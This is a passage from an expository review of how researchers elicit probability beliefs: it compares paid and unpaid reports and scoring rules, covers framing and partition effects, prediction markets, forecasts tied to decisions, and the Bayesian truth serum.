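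None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The paid groups took about three minutes longer, mostly because they had to read about the payment and answer questions on it. Those questions differed between the groups, so their scores are only roughly comparable. Burdea and Woon designed the study to detect medium-sized differences. Given the margin of error, they could have missed a gain of up to about ten percentage points in the share of correct answers under the binarized rule.

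The payment also gave participants little incentive to report accurately. The first part had five questions, and only one of them counted towards the prize. A ten-point misreport on any one question therefore cost less than a tenth of a cent under the binarized rule, and half as much under probability matching. The experiment is a fair test of these methods as researchers commonly use them online, but it does not show how large rewards would affect accuracy.

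Skill with numbers mattered far more than payment. After adjusting for attention and education, participants who had done badly on earlier, unrewarded probability questions about imagined dice and coins gave the correct answer 43 percentage points less often than those who had done well. Three questions appeared in both imagined and real forms, and people were less accurate about the real events. The drop was 12 points in the flat-fee group and similar under the binarized rule, so payment is unlikely to be the cause. Fatigue may explain the drop, since the real events always came later.

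Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared the same two paid methods with unpaid reports, again using known chances. This time the binarized rule led to systematically larger errors than unpaid reports. Probability matching also reduced accuracy, but by a smaller amount. Both paid methods took more time and effort.

The two studies had different results on which paid method is worse, but payment did not improve average accuracy in either. In the later study, numerical skill reduced errors under probability matching but not under the binarized rule. According to 190 Research Blog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, people who found probability matching difficult often tried harder and so became more accurate, but this did not happen under the binarized rule.

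### Where payment helps

Unpaid questions have an advantage when the chances are known, because people need no incentive to repeat a number or divide 100 by two. Wilson (2024), in *Costly Beliefs in Elicitation*, argues that researchers usually pay because forming a belief takes effort, or because pride or party loyalty might distort the answer. He adds that if effort is the problem, what matters is how much more a person earns for an accurate answer than for a careless one.

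The later parts of Burdea and Woon's study required more effort. Participants reported how likely each of four statements was to be true, including the false statement that more Americans work in coal than in solar power. They then reported how likely it was that a randomly chosen participant had judged each statement correctly. This second task resembles the observer's, because the forecaster has no stake in whether the other participant was right.

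Exactly 50 percent is the easiest answer for someone who hasn't thought about the question. Participants paid under the binarized rule gave that answer less often than those on a flat fee, by about 8 percentage points for the statements themselves and 14 points for the stranger's answers. Probability matching had weaker and less consistent effects.

Moving away from 50 improves a forecast only if people move in the right direction. If the people who stopped answering 50 had picked a side at random, half of them would have picked the correct one. That would have raised the share of forecasts on the correct side by about 4 points for the four statements and by 7 points for the stranger's answers. The actual increase was 9 points in both cases. The improvement on the statements therefore seems to reflect real thought, but most of the improvement on the stranger's answers could have come from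 guessing.

This seems to contradict Danz and colleagues, whose participants moved their reports towards 50 percent under the same rule. The instructions probably explain the difference. Burdea and Woon knew of the earlier result, so they described the procedure and said that accuracy paid best, but gave little detail about the chances of winning. Their participants therefore had less reason to notice that 50 percent was a safe choice.

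Less educated participants may also have benefited on the easy questions. Among attentive and numerate people without a college degree, the share of exactly correct answers was about 10 percentage points higher under the binarized rule than with a flat fee, and about 7 points higher with probability matching. Paying for accuracy did not help people who had failed an attention check or were poor with numbers, though one would expect a reward to help them if carelessness were the main problem. Burdea and Woon call the study exploratory. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, the extra benefit to less educated people was significant for each method on only one of two measures of accuracy, so a new experiment would have to confirm it.

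### Party loyalty and search engines

One of the four statements was that median household income in the United States had fallen by more than 4 percent between 2009, when President Obama took office, and 2012. The statement is true, but a Democrat who suspects that it is may still prefer not to say so, especially if a wrong answer would not reduce her pay.

The binarized rule penalises this sort of distortion far more than rounding. Suppose she believes there is an 80 percent chance that the statement is true but reports 20 percent. Her chance of winning falls by 0.6², or 36 percentage points, so with a $10 prize, defending her president would cost her $3.60 on average. With Burdea and Woon's 40-cent prize and a one-in-four chance that this statement counted, it would cost her less than four cents. Many loyal partisans would willingly pay that.

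Even if a larger prize brought Democrats' and Republicans' answers closer together, it would not necessarily show that they were reporting their beliefs more sincerely. The prize rewards agreement with the answer the researcher treats as correct, so a respondent who distrusts official statistics can win it by reporting what she thinks they show instead of what she believes.

A paid respondent can also look the answer up. *Incentives, search engines, and the elicitation of subjective beliefs* (Grewenig, Lergetporer and colleagues, 2022) studies this with experiments in representative online surveys. An answer found this way may be more accurate than an honest guess, but it doesn't measure what the respondent believed when asked. So if paid answers to factual questions are closer to the truth, the researcher needs to know whether respondents thought harder or looked the answers up.

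Burdea and Woon made searching harder by showing the statements as pictures, so that participants could not copy the text. They also chose facts that, with one exception, were not obvious from the first page of search results. Participants spent an average of 8.8 seconds on these questions under the binarized rule and 8.0 seconds with a flat fee, so widespread searching is unlikely. Pictures would be less effective today, because participants can give a screenshot to an AI model. Asking about events whose outcome is not public avoids this problem, since an observer forecasting a stranger's next move in a laboratory, for example, has nothing to look up.

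### Simple rules

Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) reviewed the evidence in *Experimental methods* and concluded that complex payment methods, though theoretically sound, do not systematically outperform unpaid questions. They suspect that confusion offsets the benefits of payment. They still see a reason to pay, because people who earn nothing for accuracy may fall back on a convenient number or shape their answers to look good. They suspect that a payment rule people can understand at once would do better than either complex payment or none.

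They favour two such rules. Under the *frequency method*, the researcher asks how many of ten people will do something and pays a fixed prize for the exact number. Under the *interval method*, the guess only has to be close. Cantoni and colleagues used the interval method for the bonus they offered students in Hong Kong.

Errors can also cost an observer more under a simple rule than under the binarized rule. Suppose an observer of the Left/Right game thinks that each of ten players has a 70 percent chance of pressing Left, independently of the others, and can win $10 for naming the number who do. Her chance of being exactly right is 26.7 percent if she says seven, 23.3 percent if she says eight, and 20.0 percent if she says six. Saying eight instead of seven costs her 33 cents on average, and saying six costs her 67 cents. Under the binarized rule with the same prize, reporting 60 or 80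 percent instead of 70 would cost her ten cents on average.

However, the researcher learns less about each observer's belief with this method. In this example, anyone who puts each player's chance of pressing Left between about 64 and 73 percent should answer seven, so the researcher cannot tell these beliefs apart. The method also needs several comparable players, so it cannot be used for forecasts of a single person's next move. Like the Hong Kong bonus, it rewards observers for reporting the most likely number instead of the average.

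Danz and colleagues also doubt that researchers need such precision. If a theory predicts that a player will change her move once she thinks Left is more than 30 percent likely, they suggest asking only whether her belief is above 30 percent. A researcher could pay for the answer by offering her a choice between a bet on Left and a lottery ticket with a 30 percent chance of the same prize. If she thinks Left is 60 percent likely, choosing the ticket would lower her chance of winning by 30 percentage points. The incentive is still weak if she thinks Left is 31 percent likely, but her mistake would also matter least in that case.

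The argument for simple rules is still largely conjecture. Charness and colleagues acknowledge that very few studies compare simple rules with unpaid questions or with complex methods. Their ranking by difficulty is also questionable. They class the binarized rule as very complex and probability matching as somewhat less so, but Burdea and Woon's participants found probability matching harder. The presentation probably matters as much as the rule. Hao and Houser (2012), in *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, compared two forms of one paid method and found that a "clock" version elicited more accurate beliefs than asking participants to state a number. The clock screened out some naive answers, and more people followed the best strategy.

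### Withholding the figures, or the payment

Another response is to keep the payment rule but tell participants less about it. Danz and colleagues got their most accurate reports from 60 students who knew only that accuracy paid best, and only one of them asked to see the details afterwards. A description without figures did nearly as well. Yet Danz and colleagues are uncomfortable with hiding the rule, because economists pay participants so that the incentives will guide their behaviour, which can't happen if participants don't know what the incentives are.

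If the figures are hidden, the accuracy may come entirely from the instruction to be accurate and the promise of a prize, rather than from the shape of the rule. Danz and colleagues could not test this because they had no unpaid group. Burdea and Woon came close with a flat-fee group, whose members were told to report their beliefs as accurately as possible. On known chances, this group did as well as the people who could win a prize for accuracy.

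Even when people accept a payment rule as a reason to be honest, other factors may influence their answers. *Compressed Beliefs* (Zihlmann, 2026) reports that stated beliefs shift with an uninformative default in the question's design, even when the incentives work as intended.

Banko-Ferran and colleagues argue that unpaid questions may be at least as accurate as paid ones while taking less time and effort. They have good evidence on whether online participants report known chances correctly, but they did not test questions that people would rather not think about or answer honestly.

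In their earlier advice, Burdea and Woon think paying for reports may not be worth the trouble when a quantity is familiar or easy to work out, or when time is short. They consider the binarized rule worthwhile for harder questions, such as what other people know, because it encourages people to form a view. Predicting which button a stranger will press is one of these harder questions. A researcher who follows their advice would pay observers under the binarized rule, describe the procedure in words, and not show the table of winning chances.

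## Whether framing effects survive payment

To find out whether the chance to win a prize for an accurate forecast protects observers from framing effects, a researcher has to vary both the prize and the wording of the question in one experiment. Very few have done so. In most of the studies below, every participant had money at stake, so the results can show that framing effects occur among paid forecasters, but not whether the effects would have been larger without the money.

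### Two wordings, with and without pay

In the Left/Right game, the test needs four random groups of observers. Two groups state the chance that the player will press Left, and two state the chance that she will press Right. Within each pair, one group receives a flat fee and the other earns money under a proper scoring rule. The wordings are equivalent because 60 percent for Left means the same as 40 percent for Right, and the quadratic rule pays the same for both answers. Suppose the averages come out like this:

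| Payment | Chance of Left | Chance of Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 60% | 50% | 110% |
| Proper scoring rule | 57% | 47% | 104% |

The total should be 100 percent, so payment has reduced the framing effect from ten points to four. If the researcher had asked everyone about Left, he would have seen only a fall from 60 to 57 percent, and could not have told whether the wording had less influence or paid observers thought differently about the player.

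The test also needs many people. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, a researcher needs about 125 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a ten-point framing effect at the usual significance level, and about 2,000 for the same chance of detecting that payment has halved the effect. A study of a few hundred people that finds no significant difference between paid and unpaid framing effects is therefore weak evidence that payment makes no difference.

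### Misreporting a belief and changing it

Whether payment reduces framing bias should depend on how the wording affects the answer. A reward gives people a reason to be accurate when they would otherwise answer carelessly or for show.

A reward is less likely to help if the wording changes what a person believes. Suppose the two layouts in the earlier inflation example led the respondent to believe the figures she gave, 29 percent with two categories and 21.5 percent with four. She would then do best to report each figure under any proper rule, and a larger prize would strengthen her reason to give two different answers.

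The wording may also determine which number someone picks if she has only a range in mind, such as 20 to 30 percent. A larger prize might make her think until she narrows the range, but only if she knows something that would help.

### A month's income for a right answer

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested whether very large rewards remove well-known errors of judgement. In 2019 they gave 1,236 students in Nairobi two questions for a flat payment, then two questions of a different kind, one of which could earn a bonus if answered correctly. The bonus was $1.30 for some students and $130 for others, the larger being more than the median student earned in a month.

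One set of questions tested anchoring. Each student calculated a number from the last digit of her phone number and her year of birth, and the result was either about 20 or about 80. She then said whether, for example, light takes more or less than that number of minutes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and gave her own estimate between 0 and 100. She earned the bonus if her estimate was within two of the correct answer.

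With $1.30 at stake, each extra point in the anchor raised the average estimate by 0.49 points, so students with the high anchor answered about 30 points higher than those with the low one. With $130 at stake, students took about a quarter longer, and each extra point raised the average estimate by 0.51 points. Given the margin of error, the large bonus could have reduced this effect by at most about 0.14 points, which would leave most of it.

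Anchoring was also about as strong when students earned only the flat payment. That comparison is less reliable because the questions without a bonus always came first, and only the size of the bonus was randomized.

These questions were factual, and few students could have worked out the distance to Jupiter by trying harder. An observer who has watched five rounds of a game has more evidence to reason from, so a reward might help her more. The bonus was also a fixed sum for a close answer, which rewards accuracy but is not a proper scoring rule.

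Another part of the experiment comes closer to the four-group test, because it varied both the wording of a probability question and the reward. In one version, students read that 1 percent of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, that the test detects 80 percent of cancers, and that 9.6 percent of healthy women also test positive. They then estimated the chance that a woman with a positive test has cancer. The other version gave the same facts as numbers of people, with a diagram. Of every 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of those test positive, as do 95 of the 990 healthy women. The answer is 8 out of 103, or about 8 percent, and most people guess far too high.

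Each student solved this problem in one format and a similar problem about car accidents in the other. The table shows how many students came within five percentage points of the right answer.

| Possible bonus | Facts given as percentages | Facts given as numbers of people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 25% |
| $1.30 | 11% | 25% |
| $130 | 8% | about 32% |

The large bonus did not narrow the gap between the formats and, if anything, widened it, though neither change from the $1.30 group was statistically significant. Students with the large bonus spent about 50% longer on these problems, but most still got the answer wrong. The choice of format had a larger effect than the hundredfold increase in pay. The comparison is a limited test of framing, because stating the problem in numbers of people also makes the arithmetic easier.

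Performance clearly improved only on trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as the price of a ball when a bat costs 100 shillings more and the two together cost 110. The large bonus raised the share of correct answers to these questions by about ten percentage points. This fits the idea that payment helps people who would otherwise give the first answer that comes to mind. Enke and colleagues also asked 68 economists and Harvard students to predict the results. On average, these forecasters expected performance to improve by about 25 percent when the small bonus replaced the flat payment, and by another 25 percent with the large bonus.

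### More categories under the same payment rule

Zihlmann tested the effect of categories by changing only their layout while keeping the event and the proper incentives the same. In one experiment, 101 people estimated how well they had done compared with the others in a random group of four. Some gave the chance that they had come first and the chance that they had not, while the rest divided 100 percent among all four ranks. Following the advice of Danz and colleagues, Zihlmann did not tell participants how much each answer would pay.

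People with two categories gave themselves a 38 percent chance of having come first, and people with four gave themselves 22 percent. Only one member of each group can come first, so an accurate average would be 25 percent. A researcher who used two categories would conclude that people were overconfident, but one who used four would not. Both layouts appear in published research.

The other three data sets show the same pattern with smaller gaps. When the layout suggested a higher even split, the average reported probability rose from 46 to 50 percent in a task about which of two urns had been picked. It rose from 38 to 46 percent for a team's chance of winning among 415 sports bettors, and from 6 to 9 percent for inflation between −2 and 2 percent among 2,477 members of the Bundesbank's household panel. The two laboratory tasks are the clearest tests of payment because the researcher controlled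 the incentives.

The basic effect seems to hold beyond these samples. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four older studies with 603 Americans and mostly confirmed that a small change in wording can suggest a different set of categories and shift people's answers. The effects were weaker than in the original studies.

Zihlmann uses the same model as the earlier formula for partition dependence. The two layouts have even splits of 50 and 25 percent, a difference of 25 points, and the answers differed by 16. The weight on the even split is therefore 16/25, or 0.64. If *q* is the average belief, the answers from the two-category layout imply

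0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × *q* = 38

so *q* is about 17 percent. By this estimate, people were underconfident, whichever layout they saw.

If people knew that they believed 17 percent, it would be odd for them to report 38. Under the binarized rule, a misreport of 21 points lowers the chance of winning by 0.21², or 4.4 percentage points. With a $10 prize, that is an expected loss of 44 cents, which is small but much larger than the loss from rounding. Zihlmann takes no position on why people lean toward an even split, but allows that they may not have clear access to their own beliefs, in which case they would not notice that they were losing money.

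### Prices in betting markets

A market might correct a bias that payment alone does not, because traders who notice the bias can profit from those who don't. Ulrich Sonnemann, Colin Camerer, Craig Fox and Thomas Langer tested this in 2013. According to The Journalist's Resource's *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, they had 192 people trade claims on future share prices, sports results and temperatures. The researchers divided the possible values of each outcome into four ranges. They merged the two lowest ranges for one group of traders and the two highest for another, so each group traded three claims.

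One set of claims was about the temperature in Münster, Germany. In one group, a claim on 20 to 23.9 degrees Celsius traded at 0.354 of its full payout, and a claim on 24 degrees or more traded at 0.496. Together, these prices imply an 85 percent chance of at least 20 degrees. In the other group, a single claim on at least 20 degrees traded at 0.707, which implies a 71 percent chance.

On average, the price of an event was higher when it was split into two claims than when it was sold as one. The difference was 27 percentage points for finance, 23 for sports and 15 for the weather. An even split over three claims gives the event 67 percent when it covers two of them and 33 percent when it covers one. If a bias toward the even split explains the whole difference in price, the even split's weight in the formula was about 0.8 for finance, 0.7 for sports and 0.45 for the weather.

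Traders could not have removed this gap even if they had understood it. Each group saw only one set of claims, so nobody could buy "at least 20 degrees" for 71 cents and sell its two halves for 85. The result shows that competition within a market does not stop the layout from affecting prices, but not what would happen if the same traders could trade in both layouts.

The researchers found a similar gap outside the laboratory, among 456 people who bet over several weeks on the 2006 basketball playoffs and football World Cup. In an example from Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, some players could bet on the Miami Heat winning 4 to 7 games or 8 to 11, while others could bet only on 4 to 11. Across all the teams, players' estimates for the separate ranges typically totaled 20 points more than the estimate for the combined range in basketball, and 15 points more in football.

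The evidence from professional markets is less direct, because nobody assigned the categories at random. In 153 markets that Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs ran on economic statistics, prices predicted the statistics reasonably well but leaned towards giving every range of values an equal chance. In 6.3 million starts by racehorses, bettors gave long shots a higher chance when fewer horses were running. Sonnemann and colleagues assume that a long shot's true chance is the same in a small field as in a large one, which is doubtful, since a horse in a small field has fewer rivals to beat. The horse races would be weak evidence on their own, but Sonnemann and colleagues argue that while other explanations may fit one of their four data sets, none fits them all.

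The rules of a market can also introduce a frame. Kloker (2018), in *Engineering Delphi-Markets for Crowd-Based Prediction*, asked 50 members of a student investment club to forecast a share price, a share index and the price of diesel, using a similar division into ranges. One group stated probabilities, a second traded alone against a computer that started every claim at 33 cents, and a third started from the prices the previous trader left. The average gap between the layouts was about 16 points for stated probabilities, 23 points for equal starting prices, and 1 point for the previous trader's prices.

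Kloker suspects that the equal starting prices acted as anchors. If so, showing traders a price of 33 cents on each claim nudged them toward an even split. Each group had only 13 to 21 people, and the best forecasters won vouchers, which made the reward a contest rather than a proper payment rule. The results therefore justify little more than a larger experiment that varies the starting prices.

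### Asking about a partner or a stranger

Bauer and Wolff (2018), in *Biases in Beliefs*, studied a subtler change in the question. Their 145 participants played 24 rounds of a game in which two people each choose one of four boxes and win €7 each if they choose different ones. Partners changed at random, and nobody learned the results between rounds. After each choice, participants stated how likely another person was to have chosen each box, and could win €7 under the binarized rule.

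The experiment had three versions of this question. Because the partner was a random member of the session, each person should have given the same answer to all three.

| Whose choice the question was about | Average chance given to the participant's own box | Participants' choices that were best given their forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| All the other participants | 23.0% | 50% |
| One person who was not the partner | 20.5% | 56% |
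| The partner | 15.9% | 72% |

A participant loses if her partner has picked the same box, so a low estimate makes her own choice look sensible. A researcher would conclude that people act on their beliefs nearly three-quarters of the time if the question was about the partner, but half the time if it was about everybody.

Folli and Wolff point out in a later version of the work, *Biases in Belief Reports*, that the question about everyone differs from the question about the partner in several ways, including the payment. Suppose a participant knows that people choose the four boxes equally often and says so. She is certain to win the prize if the question is about everyone, but has only a 62.5 percent chance if it is about one person. It is fairer to compare answers about the partner with answers about a single stranger, because the payment is identical, and those answers still differed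 by 4.6 points.

People seem to have adjusted their forecasts to justify choices they had already made. Most of the gap disappeared when 86 new participants gave their forecasts before choosing. Those asked about the partner put 19.5 percent on the box they later chose, and those asked about a stranger put 20.6 percent. This is more direct evidence of rationalisation than the earlier studies of players' forecasts provide.

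Another of Bauer and Wolff's experiments suggests that a frame can change beliefs as well as reports. They asked 214 people to choose €27, €30 or €33. For one person in each session, earnings then rose with the number of others who had chosen a different amount. Thirty-eight percent chose €33 when the instructions described a game against the whole group, compared with 57 percent when they described a series of games against one opponent at a time, with a single choice for all of them. The payoffs were the same under both descriptions, and nobody had to state a probability. If people chose according to what they expected of others, the description changed their expectations. It may instead have changed how they approached the decision, without affecting any belief they could have expressed as a number.

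### What researchers can do about the wording

Averaging the answers to several wordings works if the errors go in opposite directions. In the earlier example, the player pressed Left 55 percent of the time. Observers said 60 percent when asked about Left and 50 percent when asked about Right. The second answer implies 50 percent for Left, so the average is 55. But in the experiment on ranking first, both layouts probably pushed answers up. If people believed 17 percent, the average of 22 and 38 is 30, which is further off than the 22 from the four-category layout alone. Kloker also notes that partition dependence, unlike many individual errors, does not cancel out when researchers combine many people's forecasts.

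Zihlmann proposes assigning layouts at random and using the resulting gap in reports to estimate the underlying belief, as in the calculation that gave 17 percent. That calculation makes the average belief the same for both layouts by construction, so the match doesn't confirm the estimate. Better evidence is that, across the four data sets, the corrected figures predicted what happened, and what people themselves did, more accurately than their paid reports did.

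The method assumes that people rely on the even split equally under both layouts, which may not hold if a longer list makes them think harder. It also applies the same weight to everyone. With a weight of 0.64, a person who saw two categories and said 20 percent would get a corrected belief of minus 33 percent. The correction is therefore better for estimating a group's average belief than one person's.

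Manski took the thresholds from the respondent, which avoids suggesting a set of categories. But in Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues' test with known chances, this method hardly reduced the error when the numbers were skewed. It also doesn't help an observer who is forecasting which of two buttons a player will press.

The evidence that experience and feedback reduce bias is mixed. Observers in the experiments by Palfrey and Wang and by Hyndman and colleagues remained overconfident despite regular feedback, though neither experiment varied the wording. In Kloker's experiment, people who said they had both knowledge and experience of the subject showed a smaller gap between layouts than other participants for the share index (10 points against 19), a larger one for diesel (22 against 11), and about the same for the share price. Kloker also cites work by Winkler and Moser in which warning messages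 reduced some biases in prediction markets. None of the experiments trained people to recognise when two descriptions refer to the same event, which would be the most relevant kind of practice.

For some questions, researchers can choose a wording that helps people reason, as stating numbers of people did in the cancer problem. They can also have participants forecast before acting, or ask about a stranger instead of the partner, as Folli and Wolff recommend when matching the partner's choice would be costly.

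With only two outcomes, the simplest precaution is to show both on the same screen and require the answers to add up to 100. This prevents an observer from answering 60 for Left and 50 for Right, but the researcher still won't know whether her forecast would have been different if Right had come first.

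## Forecasts of events that cannot be checked

A researcher cannot pay people by the outcome of an event that never happens or lies far in the future. Nobody will know how many Americans would have died of Covid-19 under a different policy, and most people would not live to collect a prize for a forecast about the year 2100. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 schemes that try to reward honesty here and finds the evidence for them sparse and weak. Lehmann prefers payment by outcome wherever an outcome is available, because honesty then pays best whatever other people report.

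### Paying only if the condition occurs

Suppose the researcher wants to know how likely the player is to press Left in round six if she loses round five. He can ask before round five and pay by the quadratic rule only if she loses it. If she wins, the forecast is void. An observer who believes *p* but reports *r* then expects to lose

*c*(*r* − *p*)²

where *c* is the chance that the condition occurs. Honesty is still her best choice as long as *c* is above zero, but if *c* is 10 percent, a misreport costs her only a tenth of the usual amount. The researcher can make up for this by multiplying the top payment by ten, which costs him nothing extra on average because he pays only one time in ten.

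Lehmann applies the same reasoning to facts that are expensive to establish. A researcher could ask people how likely each of ten published studies is to replicate, then rerun only one and pay for the forecast about that study.

Conditional payment elicits the chance of an outcome in the cases where the condition occurs, which may differ from the effect of the condition. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) illustrates this with mask mandates. A forecaster expects 400,000 deaths in a bad wave of Covid-19 and 200,000 in a mild one. She thinks a mandate would cut these figures to 350,000 and 175,000, and that the government will impose one only in a bad wave. Her honest forecast is therefore 350,000 deaths if there is a mandate and 200,000 if there isn't. Someone who treats the difference as the mandate's effect will wrongly conclude that she thinks a mandate would cause 150,000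 extra deaths. The high school students in Madison could have misled researchers in the same way if they had taken "suppose" as information about themselves.

Karger and colleagues therefore ask how many deaths there would be if the government imposed the mandate immediately and everything else stayed the same. This wording targets the effect of the policy, but it rules out paying forecasters by outcome, since at most one of the two futures will happen.

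### When the forecast decides the action

Conditional payment also fails if whoever requests the forecasts uses them to choose what to do. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) gives the example of a broadcaster who has one free slot and wants an expert to forecast how likely each of two new shows is to attract ten million viewers. Suppose he will air whichever show gets the higher forecast and pay the expert up to $1 for her forecast of that show, using the quadratic rule. She thinks show X has a 60 percent chance and show Y a 10 percent chance.

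If she reports honestly, the broadcaster airs X and she expects to earn 76 cents. If she instead reports 5 percent for X and 10 percent for Y, he airs Y and she expects to earn 91 cents. A near-certain flop is easier to forecast than a promising show, so the payment rewards her for getting him to air the worse one.

The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm found a remedy for the case of a single expert. It amounts to deducting a dollar from her payment whenever the show flops. Her expected payment for an honest report is then *p*², or 36 cents for X and 1 cent for Y, so she wants the better show on air. But she can report any probability for Y below her forecast for X without changing her payment.

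The remedy fails again in a market, where each trader earns the difference between her score and the score of the forecast she replaced. Suppose the market gives X an 80 percent chance and Y a 30 percent chance, and a new trader believes the chances are 80 percent for X and 75 percent for Y. Correcting Y to 75 earns her nothing, because the broadcaster still airs X. If she raises Y to 81 instead, the broadcaster airs Y, and she expects to earn about 20 cents for improving on the old forecast of 30. (Chen and Kash give the gain as about 15 cents, but their formula yields 20.) The broadcaster gets the worse show, and later traders who share her beliefs gain nothing by correcting the forecast.

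Chen and Kash show that strict honesty is possible if every action always has some chance of being the one taken. In the simplest version, the broadcaster airs the favourite with a 95 percent chance and the other show with a 5 percent chance. He then divides the expert's score for the aired show by the chance it had of going on air. If *S* stands for the score she expects on each show, her expected payment is

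0.95 × *S*(X)/0.95 + 0.05 × *S*(Y)/0.05 = *S*(X) + *S*(Y)

The chances cancel, so she gains nothing by influencing the decision and has an equal reason to be honest about both shows.

To get honest forecasts, the broadcaster has to air the show he thinks is worse one time in twenty, which in this example lowers his chance of a hit by 2.5 percentage points on average. The payments also become erratic, with a maximum of $1.05 if the favourite airs and $20 if the other show does. Cutting the other show's chance of airing to one in a thousand would reduce the number of bad decisions but raise the $20 maximum to $1,000. Paying in chances of a prize, the usual answer to risk aversion, works poorly with this scheme because nobody can have more than a 100 percent chance of winning, so the broadcaster would have to divide all the scores by twenty.

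Randomising does not make every scheme work in a market. Chen and Kash describe one that gives a lone expert an incentive to be honest, in which a show's chance of going on air is proportional to its forecast. If the market's forecasts for two shows are 80 and 70 percent and a trader agrees with both, she still does best by changing both to 75, which erases the difference the broadcaster wanted to know about. The simple division avoids this if the organiser applies it to the difference between the two traders' scores, using the chances that the final forecasts imply.

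Forecasters must also find the lottery believable. A television company might occasionally choose a show by lottery, but few forecasters would expect a government to impose or abandon a mask mandate that way.

### Replaying a simulated world

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) pause a simulated world, describe its state in a written report, and ask 24 AI language models to forecast what will happen next. They then run the world forward from the same point 1,000 times with different random numbers. The share of runs in which an event occurs is its true chance, so researchers can immediately score even forecasts of rare or counterfactual events.

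In an epidemic simulation, the models forecast how many people would catch a disease if a quarter, half or nine-tenths of the population received a vaccine. All 23 models that answered every question did better than a benchmark that ignored the vaccine. In a strategy game, the researchers revealed one true fact about the future and asked the same question again. When the fact should have changed the forecast by more than five percentage points, the models' forecasts moved in the right direction 86 to 94 percent of the time. But the changes were the wrong size, and on average the second forecasts were no more accurate than the first.

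Every model overestimated the chance of rare events. For 940 events in a simulated city that each had a chance of at most 5 percent, the true chance averaged 1.5 percent, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5 to 30 percent. Part of this gap comes from selecting rare events, because random errors about a 1.5 percent chance can be much larger upwards than downwards. Researchers could pay human observers by the same method, but only for forecasts about the simulation, because payments for forecasts about a real epidemic would reward agreement with the programmers' model of it.

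### Rare and distant events

Because the quadratic rule hardly penalises mistakes about small chances, scores for a rare event are a poor guide to who forecast it well. The rule can even favour the worse forecaster. In an example from *The problem with the Brier score*, an event has a 10 percent chance, and one forecaster says 0 while another says 25 percent. The first, who called the event impossible, loses 0.01 on average, and the second loses 0.0225.

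More forecasts help, but a researcher may need thousands. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) examines how often different rules can distinguish two forecasts when the chance of an earthquake in each place and period is about 0.1 percent. At that rate, 5,000 cases would include about five earthquakes on average. The paper recommends that before looking at any data, researchers calculate whether they expect enough events to distinguish the forecasts.

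Some disasters would prevent the forecaster from being paid. Lehmann gives the example of an employee whose firm asks her how likely it is to go bankrupt next quarter. She can collect only if the firm survives, when the quadratic rule pays her 1 − *r*², where *r* is the chance of bankruptcy she reported. Her best report is therefore zero, whatever she believes. Anyone paid to forecast human extinction has the same incentive to report zero.

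### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a way to pay people for answers that cannot be checked against an outcome. Baillon and colleagues used it in their survey about imagined illnesses. A researcher could also use it when asking a large group of observers whether the player would have pressed Left in round six if she had won round five.

1. Each observer answers yes or no.
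2. Each observer also predicts what percentage of the group will say yes.
3. The researcher divides the share of people who gave an answer by the average share that the group predicted for it (a geometric average). Everyone who gave that answer earns the natural logarithm of the result.
4. Each observer earns a second score for her prediction, which is highest if she predicted the actual shares.

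If 30 percent say yes and the average prediction for yes was 20 percent, everyone who said yes earns ln(30/20), or about 0.41. Everyone who said no earns about ln(70/80), or −0.13. The minority answer scores better because it was more common than people expected. On the second score, an observer who predicted 30 percent earns 0, the maximum, and one who predicted 20 percent earns about −0.03.

Honest answers earn higher expected scores if people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose everyone starts out believing that either 40 percent or 10 percent of observers lean towards yes, with equal probability. An observer who leans towards yes takes this as evidence for the higher figure and predicts that 34 percent will say yes. One who leans towards no predicts 22 percent. If everyone else answers honestly, each can expect the following scores from the first question.

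| Her real opinion | Expected score if she says yes | Expected score if she says no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| No | −0.33 | 0.02 |

The calculation requires a large group of honest people who all start with the same beliefs and learn from their own opinions in the same way. Lehmann notes that people in public data sets often start with very different beliefs. He also describes a survey of energy experts in which the scores made no sense. Experts who predicted that oil prices in Australia would rise by 11 to 25 percent, or by more than 50 percent, would have earned high scores, while those who predicted a rise between those ranges would have lost points. The serum also works only for categorical answers, so a researcher who wants a probability has to offer ranges, which brings the problems of bins.

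The Bayesian truth serum is so hard to explain that most researchers tell people only that honest answers will earn the most, which Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". This assurance can greatly reduce hypothetical bias. In a 2013 study by Ray Weaver and Prelec, people who really gave money away donated 44 percent of their earnings. Those who only said what they would give named 77 percent without the assurance and 47 percent with it. Lint Barrage and Min Sok Lee found a smaller effect in 2010, when 40 percent of students voted for a real donation, 81 percent for a hypothetical one, and 66 percent for a hypothetical one with the assurance.

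These results support the assurance more than the formula behind it. Similarly, Danz and colleagues got their best reports from people who knew only that accuracy paid. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, participants received no assurance but saw their scores as they went along. They claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey progressed, which suggests that people can learn to be honest from the scores alone. The assurance is also not quite true, since honesty pays best only if other people are honest too.

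### Predicting other forecasters

*Reciprocal scoring* needs only one question. Karger and colleagues divide people with good forecasting records into two separate teams, ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast, and pay more for closer predictions. If a forecaster expects the other team to be looking for the truth, her best prediction of its median is her own best estimate of the truth.

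Karger and colleagues imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie each forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize if all three agree. They could answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Agreement on any of these answers is stable, because nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if Bob and Charlie know that one person in the group always does the work, and believe that anyone who does it will arrive at the same figure, only 500 million remains stable.

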